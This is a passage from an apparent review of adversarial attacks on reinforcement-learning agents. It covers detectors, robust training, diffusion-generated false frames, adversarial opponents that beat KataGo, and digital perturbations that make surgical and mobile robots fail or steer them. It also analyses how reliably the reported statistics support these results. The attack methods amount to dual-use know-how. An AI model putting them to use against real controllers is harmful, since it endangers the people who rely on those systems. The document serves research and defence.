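*Precision* is the share of AD³'s alarms that are genuine, and *recall* is the share of attacked episodes that set off an alarm. At a bound of 0.01, both were perfect in Pong for all five attacks against all three victims. In Freeway, both were perfect in 12 of the 15 combinations of attack and victim. AD³ did worst there with the PPO victim, missing half the episodes attacked with OSFW and 40% of those attacked with OSFW(U). These attacks changed few actions and did little harm to the return.

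Detection was harder in Breakout because attacked episodes can end before the counts have settled. Tekgul and Marchal shortened the waiting period to 60 steps, which produced false alarms. For the DQN victim, precision was 0.7 against four of the attacks. Against OSFW(U), both precision and recall fell to 0.2. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that AD³ detects all known adversarial perturbations against these policies.

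A precision of 0.7 would fall in everyday use if attacks were rarer than in the test. If the test had equal numbers of attacked and normal episodes, that precision means about four false alarms in every ten normal episodes. At that rate, if one episode in a hundred were attacked, the owner would get about forty false alarms for each real one. Tekgul and Marchal also chose AD³'s settings separately for each victim and game, using those with the best combined precision and recall, so an owner who can't test against the attacks beforehand may get worse results. AD³ is designed for attacks that continue throughout the episode, so an adversary could try to evade it by attacking less often, though this would usually reduce the damage.

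An alarm is useful only if the owner can act on it. In a further test on Pong, Tekgul and Marchal stopped the match when AD³ raised an alarm and counted a defeat only if the opponent had already reached 21 points. Under this rule, the victim lost no matches at bounds of 0.01 and 0.02. The agent trained with SA-MDP lost nine or ten of its ten matches at 0.02, depending on the attack.

Stopping the match prevents a formal defeat but doesn't recover the points already lost. If each step is one decision, the detector ignores the first 27 seconds, and the victim could be far behind by the time it raises an alarm. Tekgul and Marchal don't report the score at that moment. In games like Freeway, where points only accumulate, a suspended agent also forfeits everything it would have earned in the rest of the episode, which may be enough for an adversary who only wants low reward.

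### What robust training costs on the robots

A more direct way to make an agent robust is to train it against the strongest adversary available. Li and colleagues did this on four simulated robots and found that the agents became much harder to attack but also much worse at the task. Without any attack, their returns were lower than those of ordinary agents by 32% on Hopper, 56% on Walker2d, 68% on Ant and 72% on HalfCheetah.

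When training against a strong adversary produces a poor policy, the cause may be the training process rather than the task. A strong adversary sharply lowers the value of fragile policies, which often lie between a mediocre robust policy and a good one, so training that improves the policy in small steps can't get from one to the other. In an example with two states, about a third of the starting policies got stuck at a poor solution.

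Their remedy, BARPO, trains the agent against a weaker adversary that changes the policy's action probabilities as much as possible without seeking the lowest return. BARPO also mixes in some ordinary training. Each cell in the table gives the average return without an attack and then under the most damaging of six attacks, which included SA-RL and PA-AD. Li and colleagues trained 17 agents with each method and reported the median.

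| Robot | ε | Ordinary PPO | SA-MDP training | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,081 → 79 | 3,518 → 1,286 | 3,684 → 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,662 → 336 | 4,875 → 997 | 4,732 → 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 5,048 → −213 | 4,780 → 1,443 | 4,837 → 3,181 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,381 → −3,107 | 5,367 → 2,355 | 5,024 → 2,825 |

On Walker2d, the best attack removed 93% of the ordinary agent's return but only 43% of the BARPO agent's, and the defence did not reduce the return in normal operation. On Ant, the defence prevented the adversary from making the robot lose points overall, but it reduced the normal return by about 7%.

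The price was much higher in one of the experiments by Nakanishi and colleagues. They used SAC, a training algorithm that reuses stored experience and often reaches higher returns than PPO. On HalfCheetah, an ordinary SAC agent earned 10,985 and fell to −51 under the worst of their attacks. Their robust version earned 6,027 and kept 4,647. If one considers only the average return, the robust agent is the better choice only when attacks occur in more than about half of all episodes:

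$$10{,}985(1-q)-51q=6{,}027(1-q)+4{,}647q\quad\Rightarrow\quad q\approx0.51.$$

An owner who fears a single disastrous episode may choose differently. How much the defence reduces normal return also depends on the robot. On Walker2d, adding the SA-MDP penalty to SAC lowered the normal return only slightly, from 5,866 to 5,840, and raised the return under the worst attack from 337 to 5,180.

Undefended agents are sometimes robust. On Hopper, the worst attack reduced an undefended SAC agent's score only from 3,199 to 2,979, while an undefended PPO agent's score fell from 3,018 to 871 at the same bound. Hopper agents are therefore not always easy to attack, and the fragility seen in earlier experiments is partly due to PPO.

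An agent that seems robust can also fail when the adversary is trained differently. Nakanishi and colleagues attacked a PPO agent on Walker2d that had been trained with the SA-MDP penalty. SA-RL and PA-AD adversaries trained with PPO left it with 4,101 and 3,967 points out of 4,323, but the same two attacks trained with SAC reduced it to 293 and 281. Anyone who tested only the PPO-trained adversaries would have thought the agent almost immune. All the "worst attack" figures in this research, including those for BARPO, have the same weakness, because they cover only the attacks that researchers tried.

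In January 2026, Schott and colleagues proposed to adjust the strength of the training attack from one moment to the next. They allow an attack only if a policy adapted to it could still reach the value

$$Q_{\text{worst}}+\alpha\,(Q_{\text{normal}}-Q_{\text{worst}}).$$

If a situation is normally worth 100 and the worst attack makes it worth −20, setting $\alpha=0.3$ means the attack must leave the agent able to earn at least 16. This allows strong attacks where the agent can recover, but only weak ones where one mistake would be fatal. Schott and colleagues report that intermediate values of $\alpha$ produced agents that resisted a wide range of perturbation sizes without losing their normal performance.

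### Pictures that show something false

All these defences are designed to resist small changes to every pixel. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, published in November 2025, introduces SHIFT, an attack that does not limit how much each pixel can change and alters what the image shows. It can remove a pedestrian from the camera image in a driving simulator or move the ball in Pong.

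SHIFT uses a diffusion model, a kind of network that creates an image by removing noise in several steps. The attacker trains it on normal play to generate a plausible next frame from the last four frames and actions. During the attack, the attacker uses gradients to steer each denoising step towards images that make the victim choose an action with a low $Q$ value in the true state. An autoencoder trained on normal frames helps keep the images realistic. The attacker knows the victim's policy and defences, and can always see the true state.

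SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O generates each image from the true history, so most of the scene stays correct. SHIFT-I continues from the false images that the victim has already received, building a self-consistent imaginary episode. For example, the images might show that the victim has passed a crossing when it is still in front of it.

The researchers tested both against five defended agents. SA-DQN is the SA-MDP agent, and WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN come from later robust training methods. DP-DQN and DMBP use a diffusion model of their own to reconstruct the true picture from an altered one. The table gives average returns over ten episodes with an attack at every step. Without an attack, an ordinary DQN scores 21 on Pong, 34 on Freeway and 40 in the driving simulator AirSim.

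| Agent | Pong, SHIFT-O | Pong, SHIFT-I | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I | AirSim, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | −21 | −21 | 1.2 | 12.2 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21 | −20.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21 | −21 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 | −21 | 10.2 | 15.0 | 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 | −21 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | −14.0 | −20.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 | 6.2 |

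In Pong, SHIFT-I reduced every defended agent's score to the minimum or within half a point of it. On Bank Heist it reduced all their scores to zero. On Road Runner it did the same to all but CAR-DQN, which kept 260 points, compared with the 13,500 an ordinary agent normally scores. The defended Freeway agents again kept a good part of their score, but SHIFT still lowered their scores more than conventional attacks did, which left DP-DQN with about 29 to 31 points at bounds of up to 15 grey levels.

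The researchers also limited SHIFT to attacking in a quarter of the steps, choosing those where the $Q$ values differed most. SHIFT-O became much weaker, and the agent defended by DMBP still scored 31 points on Freeway. SHIFT-I lost little of its effect and sometimes did more damage than before. But the limit is less strict than it sounds, because SHIFT-I still sends the victim generated images in the steps that don't count as attacks, to keep the imaginary episode going, so the victim never sees the real game.

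Speed is the main obstacle for a realistic adversary. Generating one image takes about 0.2 seconds on a powerful graphics card, but the time limit on Pong is 16 ms. Twelve frames would pass and the victim would make three decisions before the first image was ready. The paper calls this speed feasible for real-time use, which could be true against a victim that acts fewer than five times a second. It isn't true for these Atari games, and the results depend on a simulator that waits for each image. The printed algorithm runs the diffusion model 25 times per image, so a faster version seems possible, but it would have to be about twelve times as fast.

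The other conditions are less of a problem. The victims see single frames, so the attacker has no stored frames to rewrite, and the training takes place on a copy of the game. However, SHIFT-I would be exposed as soon as the victim received one true frame, which would contradict the imaginary episode.

### Whether ε measures what an observer would notice

Moving the ball in Pong turns some pixels from bright to dark and others from dark to bright. These changes are many times larger than 0.01, so SHIFT would exceed every bound used in the Atari experiments. Yet its images are nearly identical to the originals by two common measures of similarity. SSIM compares the structure of two images, and LPIPS compares how an image-recognition network responds to them. Identical images have an SSIM of 1 and an LPIPS of 0. On Freeway, SHIFT-O had an SSIM of 0.999 and an LPIPS of 0.0008. A PGD perturbation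 of one grey level was slightly further from the original on both measures, at 0.997 and 0.0018, and one of 15 grey levels scored 0.746 and 0.167.

Much simpler changes also go far beyond these bounds. Korkmaz had proposed attacking agents by changing the brightness and contrast of the picture, or by blurring, rotating or shifting it. Such attacks need no knowledge of the victim and almost no computing time. The SHIFT paper tested them against three of its agents. The returns in the table are for Pong, and the similarity scores are for Freeway.

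| Change to the picture | SSIM | LPIPS | Ordinary DQN | SA-DQN | DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.943 | 0.046 | −21 | 11 | 20 |
| Blur | 0.597 | 0.354 | −21 | −20 | 20 |
| Rotation by one degree | 0.824 | 0.035 | −20 | −18 | 14.6 |
| Shift by one pixel | 0.605 | 0.074 | −21 | −21 | 17.8 |

Shifting the image by one pixel made the SA-MDP agent lose 21–0, although the ball, the paddles and the distances between them stayed the same. The agent had learned in training to ignore small changes in brightness, but a shift can change the pixels along every edge by a large amount. On Freeway, the same four changes left the ordinary agent with 18 to 27 points out of 34, so they do not reliably minimise the reward.

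The measures also differ in how they rank changes by conspicuousness. SSIM scores the one-pixel shift as worse than noise of 15 grey levels, while LPIPS scores the noise as worse. Without the original for comparison, a person watching the game would probably see the noise at once and miss the shift. The paper reports no trial with human observers, but it treats a rotation of three degrees as easy to see.

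Automatic detectors give a third ordering. Two detectors that look for unusual changes between consecutive frames both flagged MinBest, an attack that repeatedly lowers the score of the preferred action, at a bound of one grey level. They missed PGD and PA-AD at the same bound, and also missed the one-degree rotation, the one-pixel shift and both versions of SHIFT. So $\varepsilon$ doesn't determine whether these detectors flag an attack. A person won't see a perturbation with a very small bound, but may also miss one with a large bound.

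The simple changes fail against DMBP, a defence that repairs the picture. The defended agent still scored between 14.6 and 20 points in Pong under all four. After the researchers retrained DMBP's diffusion model on randomly rotated and shifted pictures, the agent also scored 20 points under a three-degree rotation and 18.8 under a larger shift.

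## Tests on physical robots, in shared environments and on deployed systems

Nearly all the attacks described so far change data on its way to the victim. A pedestrian who wants to confuse a self-driving car, however, can alter its camera image only by moving around in front of the car. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied an adversary with the same limitation. It shares the victim's environment and influences the victim's observations only through its own movements.

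### Opponents that win by falling over

Gleave and colleagues used four two-player games in the MuJoCo simulator. In Kick and Defend, one humanoid robot takes a penalty kick and another keeps goal. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The other two games are sumo matches, one between humanoids and one between four-legged Ants. Each robot observes its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints.

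Because the victim's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process, as it does when it alters observations. Here it chooses movements instead of altered inputs, so it is limited by what its body can do rather than by a perturbation bound. It doesn't need access to the victim's weights or memory, but it has to play against the victim many times. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary with PPO for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The victims had trained for 680 to 1,360 million steps against older versions of their opponents. If a step lasts 15 ms, as in the standard Humanoid task, 20 million steps would take three and a half days of continuous play, so a real adversary would want to practise on a copy of the victim.

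Losing is the victim's worst possible result in these games, so the adversary's win rate is the share of episodes in which it minimises the victim's reward.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of games as the blocker, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. It lay contorted on the ground throughout, and the runner fell over without being touched. Strange behaviour alone doesn't have this effect, because opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games.

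To check why the adversary wins, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's reading of its opponent's position with a constant. This "masked" runner won 99% of its games against the adversary, but against a normal blocker it lost 78%, up from 47%. The adversary therefore wins by influencing what the runner observes, even though it never edits the observations.

The attack was less reliable in sumo, where a player who falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its matches while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of its matches against the other two victims, less often than the best ordinary opponents did. It did even worse with Ants, possibly because the victim sees only 15 numbers describing its opponent's joints, compared with 24 for humanoids.

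These win rates are for the best of five training runs against each victim. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) describes a later method that won 89% of games in Kick and Defend, where the best earlier method won 80%. In You Shall Not Pass it won 67%, compared with the 86% that Gleave and colleagues had found, so the results probably depend a good deal on the training run and the set-up.

In You Shall Not Pass, training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the original had. They used a cruder method, lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner.

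### Superhuman Go programs

The humanoid victims weren't especially good at their games, and a stronger victim might have been harder to fool. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search that looks ahead from the current position. Search is measured in *visits* per move, and with 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

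The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training and play it could run KataGo's network on any position, but it had no access to the weights. It learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo and used the network to predict KataGo's replies to its moves.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After only 20 days of training on one V100 graphics processor, it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Once KataGo had a simple rule against early passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

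Wang and colleagues repeated the attack with this rule in place and got a different adversary. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture. This *cyclic* adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary used 600 visits and is generally a poor player that amateurs can beat.

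Training the adversary took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. An attacker with 100 of these GPUs would need about three weeks. Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

### Three defences for Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped working, and won none of 50 games against a later version of KataGo that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 V100 days. After that, it won 47% of its games against the same version when KataGo used 4,096 visits, but only 7 of 40 games when KataGo used 100,000.

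In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. One was an arms race of nine rounds, in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Some researchers had suspected that convolutional networks caused the weakness.

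| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
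| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" adversary exploited a new weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it from recapturing. Training this adversary took 6% of the computing used to train its victim. All the other adversaries in the table used variants of the cyclic attack. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but training KataGo against one variant didn't protect it well against the next.

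The defences made the attacks less reliable. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. Training the separate adversary took less than 5% of the computing used to train its victim. It usually won when the victim used 512 visits, but almost never at 4,096. The adversary from the final round took 26% and still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. An owner who can run more search therefore gains some protection, but none of the three defences prevented new attacks.

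### Changing the road or the robot

An adversary can also change the physical conditions instead of the victim's input. Xiao and colleagues tested this in simulation. They changed road friction and bump size in the driving simulator TORCS, and the mass and inertia of body parts in the HalfCheetah and Hopper robots. Each value could change by up to 10%. The attacker doesn't need the victim's weights, but has to see how the victim behaves under many different changes.

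The attacker aimed to bring the victim to a chosen bad state, such as an overturned Hopper or a car off the road. Xiao and colleagues compared random search with a network trained by reinforcement learning to propose the changes. The table gives the remaining distance to the target state, so lower numbers are better for the attacker.

| Task | Trained search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.0017 | 1.89 |
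| HalfCheetah | 5.76 | 7.91 |
| TORCS | 22.75 | 25.02 |

Hopper was the only task where the trained search reached the target almost exactly. On TORCS, it got just 9% closer than random search. The distances don't show how much reward the victims lost, and a robot can end up far from the attacker's target and still fail at its task.

Xiao and colleagues consider this kind of attack a more realistic risk than changes to observations or actions, because it doesn't require breaking into the victim's software. That seems right for a road surface, which an attacker could prepare in advance, but changing a robot's mass distribution would require physical access to the robot.

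Controllers for walking robots often cope well with sensor noise and unexpected pushes. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, found that even state-of-the-art robust learned controllers for four-legged robots can fail badly under carefully chosen sequences of small disturbances. They present their search method as a first step towards verifying such controllers. Finding a damaging sequence in a test is easier than applying one to a robot that is walking past, so the result is stronger evidence that the weakness exists than that an outsider could exploit it.

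### Robots that learned by imitation

Much recent work on robot arms and mobile robots tests attacks on policies that learned by copying human demonstrations. These policies were trained without a reward, so researchers measure how often they complete a task. The results are only indirect evidence about reward. A robot that drops its load would presumably score badly under any sensible reward, but a success rate doesn't show how close the outcome is to the worst possible one. These policies also usually have no $Q$ or $V$ for an attacker to exploit.

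Like the victims in the earlier sections, these policies use a neural network with fixed weights to turn camera images into actions. Three studies of such policies used different hardware and measured different things. *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (Yin, Chai and colleagues, 2026) is the newest.

| Study | Robots | Work during the attack | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* | Simulated arm | Adding one stored pattern | Task success |
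| Yin and colleagues | Three simulated robots and one physical robot | Choosing among stored patches | Reaching the attacker's target |
| Jin and colleagues | Physical surgical robot | 0.1 ms to about 5 seconds per image | Task success |

*How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* compares five learning methods on a simulated arm that had to lift a cube, move a drinks can to another bin, or fit a square nut over a rod. It attacks each policy with one universal perturbation of up to 16 grey levels. The table gives success rates without and then with the attack, averaged over 150 attempts.

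| Learning method | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | 97% → 7% | 76% → 0% | 50% → 0% |
| LSTM-GMM | 95% → 0% | 90% → 5% | 51% → 0% |
| Implicit behaviour cloning | 76% → 69% | 2% → 1% | 0% → 1% |
| Diffusion Policy | 100% → 47% | 97% → 0% | 96% → 1% |
| VQ-BET | 100% → 41% | 97% → 1% | 59% → 2% |

On the two harder tasks, the attack made nearly every policy fail almost every time. Implicit behaviour cloning looks robust on these tasks only because it rarely succeeded at them even without the attack. Results were much less consistent for lifting a cube, which leaves more room for error. Under attack, the success rates of Diffusion Policy and VQ-BET varied between training seeds with a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points.

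Perturbations computed for one learning method often worked on another. The paper reports that such transferred attacks reduced success on the Lift task by as much as 88%. That figure must refer to LSTM-GMM, whose success rate fell from 95% to 11%, but random noise of the same strength alone reduced it to 41%. The evidence is better on the Can task, where a perturbation computed for Diffusion Policy reduced the success rate of plain behaviour cloning to 1%, while noise left it at 72%.

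Jin and colleagues ran 620 trials on a da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a widely used surgical robot. The robot worked on artificial tissue, either picking up a piece of foam that stood in for dead tissue (debridement) or inserting a needle (suturing). ACT, Diffusion Policy and π0 are three kinds of controller. Each success rate in the table is based on ten trials, for attacks that tried to disrupt the task in any way.

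| Attack | Debridement: ACT | Diffusion | π0 | Suturing: ACT | Diffusion | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 70% | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| Random noise | 90% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Fixed perturbation | 60% | 50% | 0% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| PGD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained generator | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The fixed perturbation took 0.1 ms per image to apply, but some controllers still worked about half the time. PGD made every attempt fail, but it also slowed the video, which may have contributed to the failures. An adversary who isn't allowed to delay the victim couldn't use it. The trained generator was as effective as PGD and far faster. Unlike the other attacks, it had no hard limit on how much each pixel could change, and it learned to produce changes that resemble a shift in lighting.

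### Steering a robot instead of stopping it

Yin and colleagues tried to drive the robot to a place of their choosing, rather than only make it fail. Before the attack, they computed four patches that push the robot's movements forward, backward, left or right. During the attack, a human operator watched the robot and pressed a key to place one of the patches in its camera image. CopyCAT had earlier similarly used stored masks to control a DQN's actions, but a second policy took the place of the human operator.

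The physical robot was an iRobot Create 3, a small wheeled robot that had learned to navigate indoors. Four researchers acted as operators, made ten attempts each and reached the attacker's target in all 40. They also succeeded in all 40 attempts on each of the three simulated tasks. A single patch was less dependable. On the physical robot, it shifted the planned movement in the intended direction in 75% to 97% of test images, depending on how the victim generated its actions. In one of the simulated tasks, the robot drifted steadily off course when the same patch stayed on throughout an attempt. The operators succeeded because they could see each error and correct it with the next key press.

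The attack needs almost no computation while the robot is moving, because the operator only switches between stored patches each time the policy plans its next movements. But each patch covers a quarter of the image and can change pixels by up to 64 grey levels, so anyone watching the video would probably notice it. Smaller patches also had some effect, but the operators struggled to complete one of the simulated tasks with them.

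An operator with this much control could presumably also keep the robot away from its proper goal indefinitely, which would be close to minimising its reward, but Yin and colleagues didn't test this.

Jin and colleagues had much less success at steering the robot. Their fixed perturbation shifted the targeted joint by less than 1% in the intended direction, and PGD often pushed it slightly the other way. The trained generator did best, with a shift of up to 4.6% per step. Small shifts can add up over many steps. But in most of these trials the robot failed its task without going where the attacker wanted, so making a robot fail is weak evidence that an attacker controls what it does.

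### Physical robots, but digital perturbations

Two of these studies used real robots, but both added the perturbations digitally, by editing the video between the camera and the policy. Yin and colleagues list their attack as physically realisable in a comparison with earlier work, but they also name printed patches as future work. A printed patch would change in size, angle and brightness in the camera's view as the robot moved, and an attacker couldn't swap it with a key press.

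Editing the video is more plausible in telesurgery, where the surgeon and the robot may be in different countries. According to Jin and colleagues, such systems are moving from private lines to commercial mobile and fibre networks, and earlier researchers had intercepted a surgeon's commands on a connection without authentication. Intercepting commands doesn't show that an attacker could rewrite video in real time, though. Jin and colleagues assumed that their attacker could do this and had the controller's weights.

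Ordinary video compression could also weaken these attacks. When Jin and colleagues applied JPEG compression to the attacked images, ACT's success rate on debridement rose from 60% to 80% under the fixed perturbation and from 0% to 30% under PGD. It stayed at zero under the trained generator, because compression preserves broad changes in brightness. Adversarial training was a worse defence, as it reduced ACT's success rate without any attack from 90% to 30%, and ACT still failed every attempt under the generator.

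### A Go program in public use

None of these robots was in service, and Jin and colleagues point out that learned policies aren't yet in clinical use for surgery. Of these experiments, the one on KGS, a public Go server, came closest to an attack on a deployed system. An expert Go player on the team behind the KataGo attack studied the cyclic adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Under normal playing conditions, the player won more than 90% of the games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone else operated. The player also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone.

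This attack meets most of the conditions for a realistic adversary. The player couldn't pause or rewind a game, alter the bot's input or memory, or see its weights, and had to keep to the normal pace of play. However, the player learned the method from an adversary that had trained for 2,223 V100 days with access to KataGo's network. Once such a weakness is known, other people can exploit it without repeating that training. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several Go programs, including FineArt, whose code isn't public.

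KataGo also shows why an absence of known attacks shouldn't be treated as evidence of safety. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them. A system may go years in public use without a known attack because it is robust, or because nobody has had both the means and a reason to attack it. Some attacks may also look like ordinary failures. If an altered image makes a robot miss its grasp, an owner who doesn't keep the images may never find out why.

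## How far the measurements support the word "reliably"

The cyclic attack won all 1,048 games of one test when KataGo played without search. The evidence for attacks on most Atari agents is much more limited, because Tekgul and Marchal averaged results over only ten games for each combination of victim, attack and perturbation bound. An attack that won all ten games could still fail often, which is far less likely for one that won more than a thousand in a row.

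### Ten defeats in ten games

Suppose an attack defeats the victim with probability $p$ in each match, and the matches are independent. The chance of $n$ defeats in $n$ matches is $p^n$. The one-sided 95% lower bound on $p$ is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=0.05^{1/n}.$$

If an agent loses all ten matches under attack, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the attack's success rate is 74%. An attack that failed in one match out of four would still produce ten straight defeats about 6% of the time. Raising the bound to 95% takes 59 straight defeats, and raising it to 99% takes 299.

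The last column of the table shows the bound each study could reach if the attack succeeded in every episode.

| Study | Victims trained | Episodes per result | Spread reported | Best possible lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tekgul and Marchal | 1 per game and algorithm | 10 (Atari), 50 (robots) | Standard deviation in the tables | 74%, 94% |
| Sun and colleagues | Apparently 1 per game and algorithm | 1,000 (Atari), 50 (robots) | Standard deviation | 99.7%, 94% |
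| Hussenot and colleagues, CopyCAT | 5 per game | 80 per victim | For forced actions, not for reward | 99.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, DreamerV3 | 1 per task | 5 | None | 55% |
| Cyclic attack on KataGo, no search | 1 | 1,048 | Number of wins | 99.7% |
| Yin and colleagues, physical robot | 1 | 40 | Number of successes | 93% |

How reliable an attack is also depends on what counts as success. UAP-O, the universal attack that works with any kind of frame stack, defeated the undefended DQN victim on Pong in all ten matches at a bound of 0.01. The returns had a mean of −19.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, which fits eight scores of −20 and two of −19 and rules out even one score of −21, the minimum. With no 21–0 defeats in ten matches, the true rate of such defeats is below 26%, with 95% confidence.

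PA-AD's result on Pong is much stronger. Sun and colleagues report a reward of −21 ± 0 over 1,000 matches, in whole numbers. If the victim had won even one match by one point, the standard deviation would have been about 0.7, which rounds to 1. Assuming ordinary rounding, the victim therefore lost all 1,000 matches. Nearly half of them could still have ended 21–1, however, so the figures are stronger evidence that the attack reliably wins than that it reliably reduces the reward to its minimum.

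### Failed attacks behind an average

When Tekgul and Marchal ran FGSM at a bound of 0.02 against the Pong agent with SA-MDP training, the agent lost nine of its ten matches, which the mean return of −14.6 does not show on its own. With the standard deviation of 8.8, that mean would fit nine defeats by 17 or 18 points and one victory by about 11.

The attack that steers a DQN towards its lowest $Q$ is a more extreme case. It reduced the average score on Road Runner from 46,278 to 5,765, a fall of 88%, but the standard deviation was 12,331. Scores of zero in 82% of episodes and about 32,000 in the other 18% would produce this mean and spread. Other distributions would too, but all must include some very high scores. PA-AD's result on the same victim was 0 ± 0, which means that every measured episode scored zero.

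Standard deviations are sometimes confused with confidence intervals. As *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) explains, the standard deviation describes how much individual runs vary, while the interval describes the uncertainty in their mean. For $n$ runs with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it uses the usual approximation

$$\mu\pm1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}.$$

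Under the PA-AD attack, the A2C victim's average reward on Pong was −13, with a standard deviation of 6. Over 1,000 matches, the confidence interval is about 0.4 points either side of that average, but single matches typically differed from it by several points. Running more matches would make the average more precise but would not make the attack more reliable.

The approximation can also be inaccurate when there are few episodes and the scores cluster at the minimum. For OSFW on Pong, with a return of −20 ± 3 over ten matches, it gives an interval from −21.9 to −18.1, which extends below the lowest possible score of −21. For UAP-S, with −21 ± 0, the interval has zero width. But ten matches can't rule out the attack failing 26% of the time, and if the victim won each of those matches 21–0, the true mean would be about −10.

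Other formulas for the confidence interval don't remove the difficulty. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calculated several kinds of 95% confidence interval from ten runs of a DQN on a simple navigation task and compared them with the mean of 250 runs. Four of the intervals did not contain that mean. One that makes few assumptions did, but intervals of that kind are extremely wide even with many runs.

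Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend two ways of summarising scores, only one of which suits this question. The interquartile mean does not, because it discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. In the earlier example of eight 21–0 defeats and two 21–0 victories, the ordinary mean is −12.6, while the interquartile mean is −21, because it drops both failed attacks. Discarding extreme scores makes sense when comparing learning algorithms, where one freak score can distort the result, but here those scores are evidence of how reliable the attack is.

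Their other recommendation, the score distribution, keeps the failures. For every threshold $\tau$, it gives the share of the $N$ scores $x_i$ that lie above it:

$$\hat F(\tau)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[x_i>\tau].$$

On Pong, $\hat F(-21)$ is the share of matches in which the attack did not force the minimum reward, and $\hat F(0)$ is the share the victim won. In the example, both are 20%.

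### Near copies, and only one trained agent

The bound of 74% assumes ten independent matches, but Atari games are deterministic unless the software adds randomness. Without that randomness, a DQN that always takes its highest-valued action, under a fixed perturbation, would play the same match every time, so ten matches would provide no more evidence than one.

Experimenters often vary the start of a game by making the agent do nothing for a random number of frames. Machado and colleagues point out that this has no effect in Freeway, and that the game is still deterministic after the first move. They recommend sticky actions instead, where the game has a 25% chance at every step of repeating the previous action. When they tested this setting on an algorithm that memorises good sequences of actions, its score on Space Invaders fell from 1,432 to 148, while a DQN's score barely changed, from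 673 to 687. Sticky actions might similarly expose a perturbation that works only along one familiar course of play.

Hussenot and colleagues used sticky actions in all their CopyCAT experiments. Tekgul and Marchal say they used different random seeds for training and evaluation, but they don't mention sticky actions in their set-up. Their ten matches weren't all identical, since the score on Freeway under UAP-S varied by 0.8. Either the play or the perturbation must have differed, but it's unclear by how much. The name of the software environment can show whether sticky actions were used. In the Farama Foundation's current version, environments whose names end in "NoFrameskip-v4" have no sticky actions, while the "v5" ones repeat the previous action with probability 0.25.

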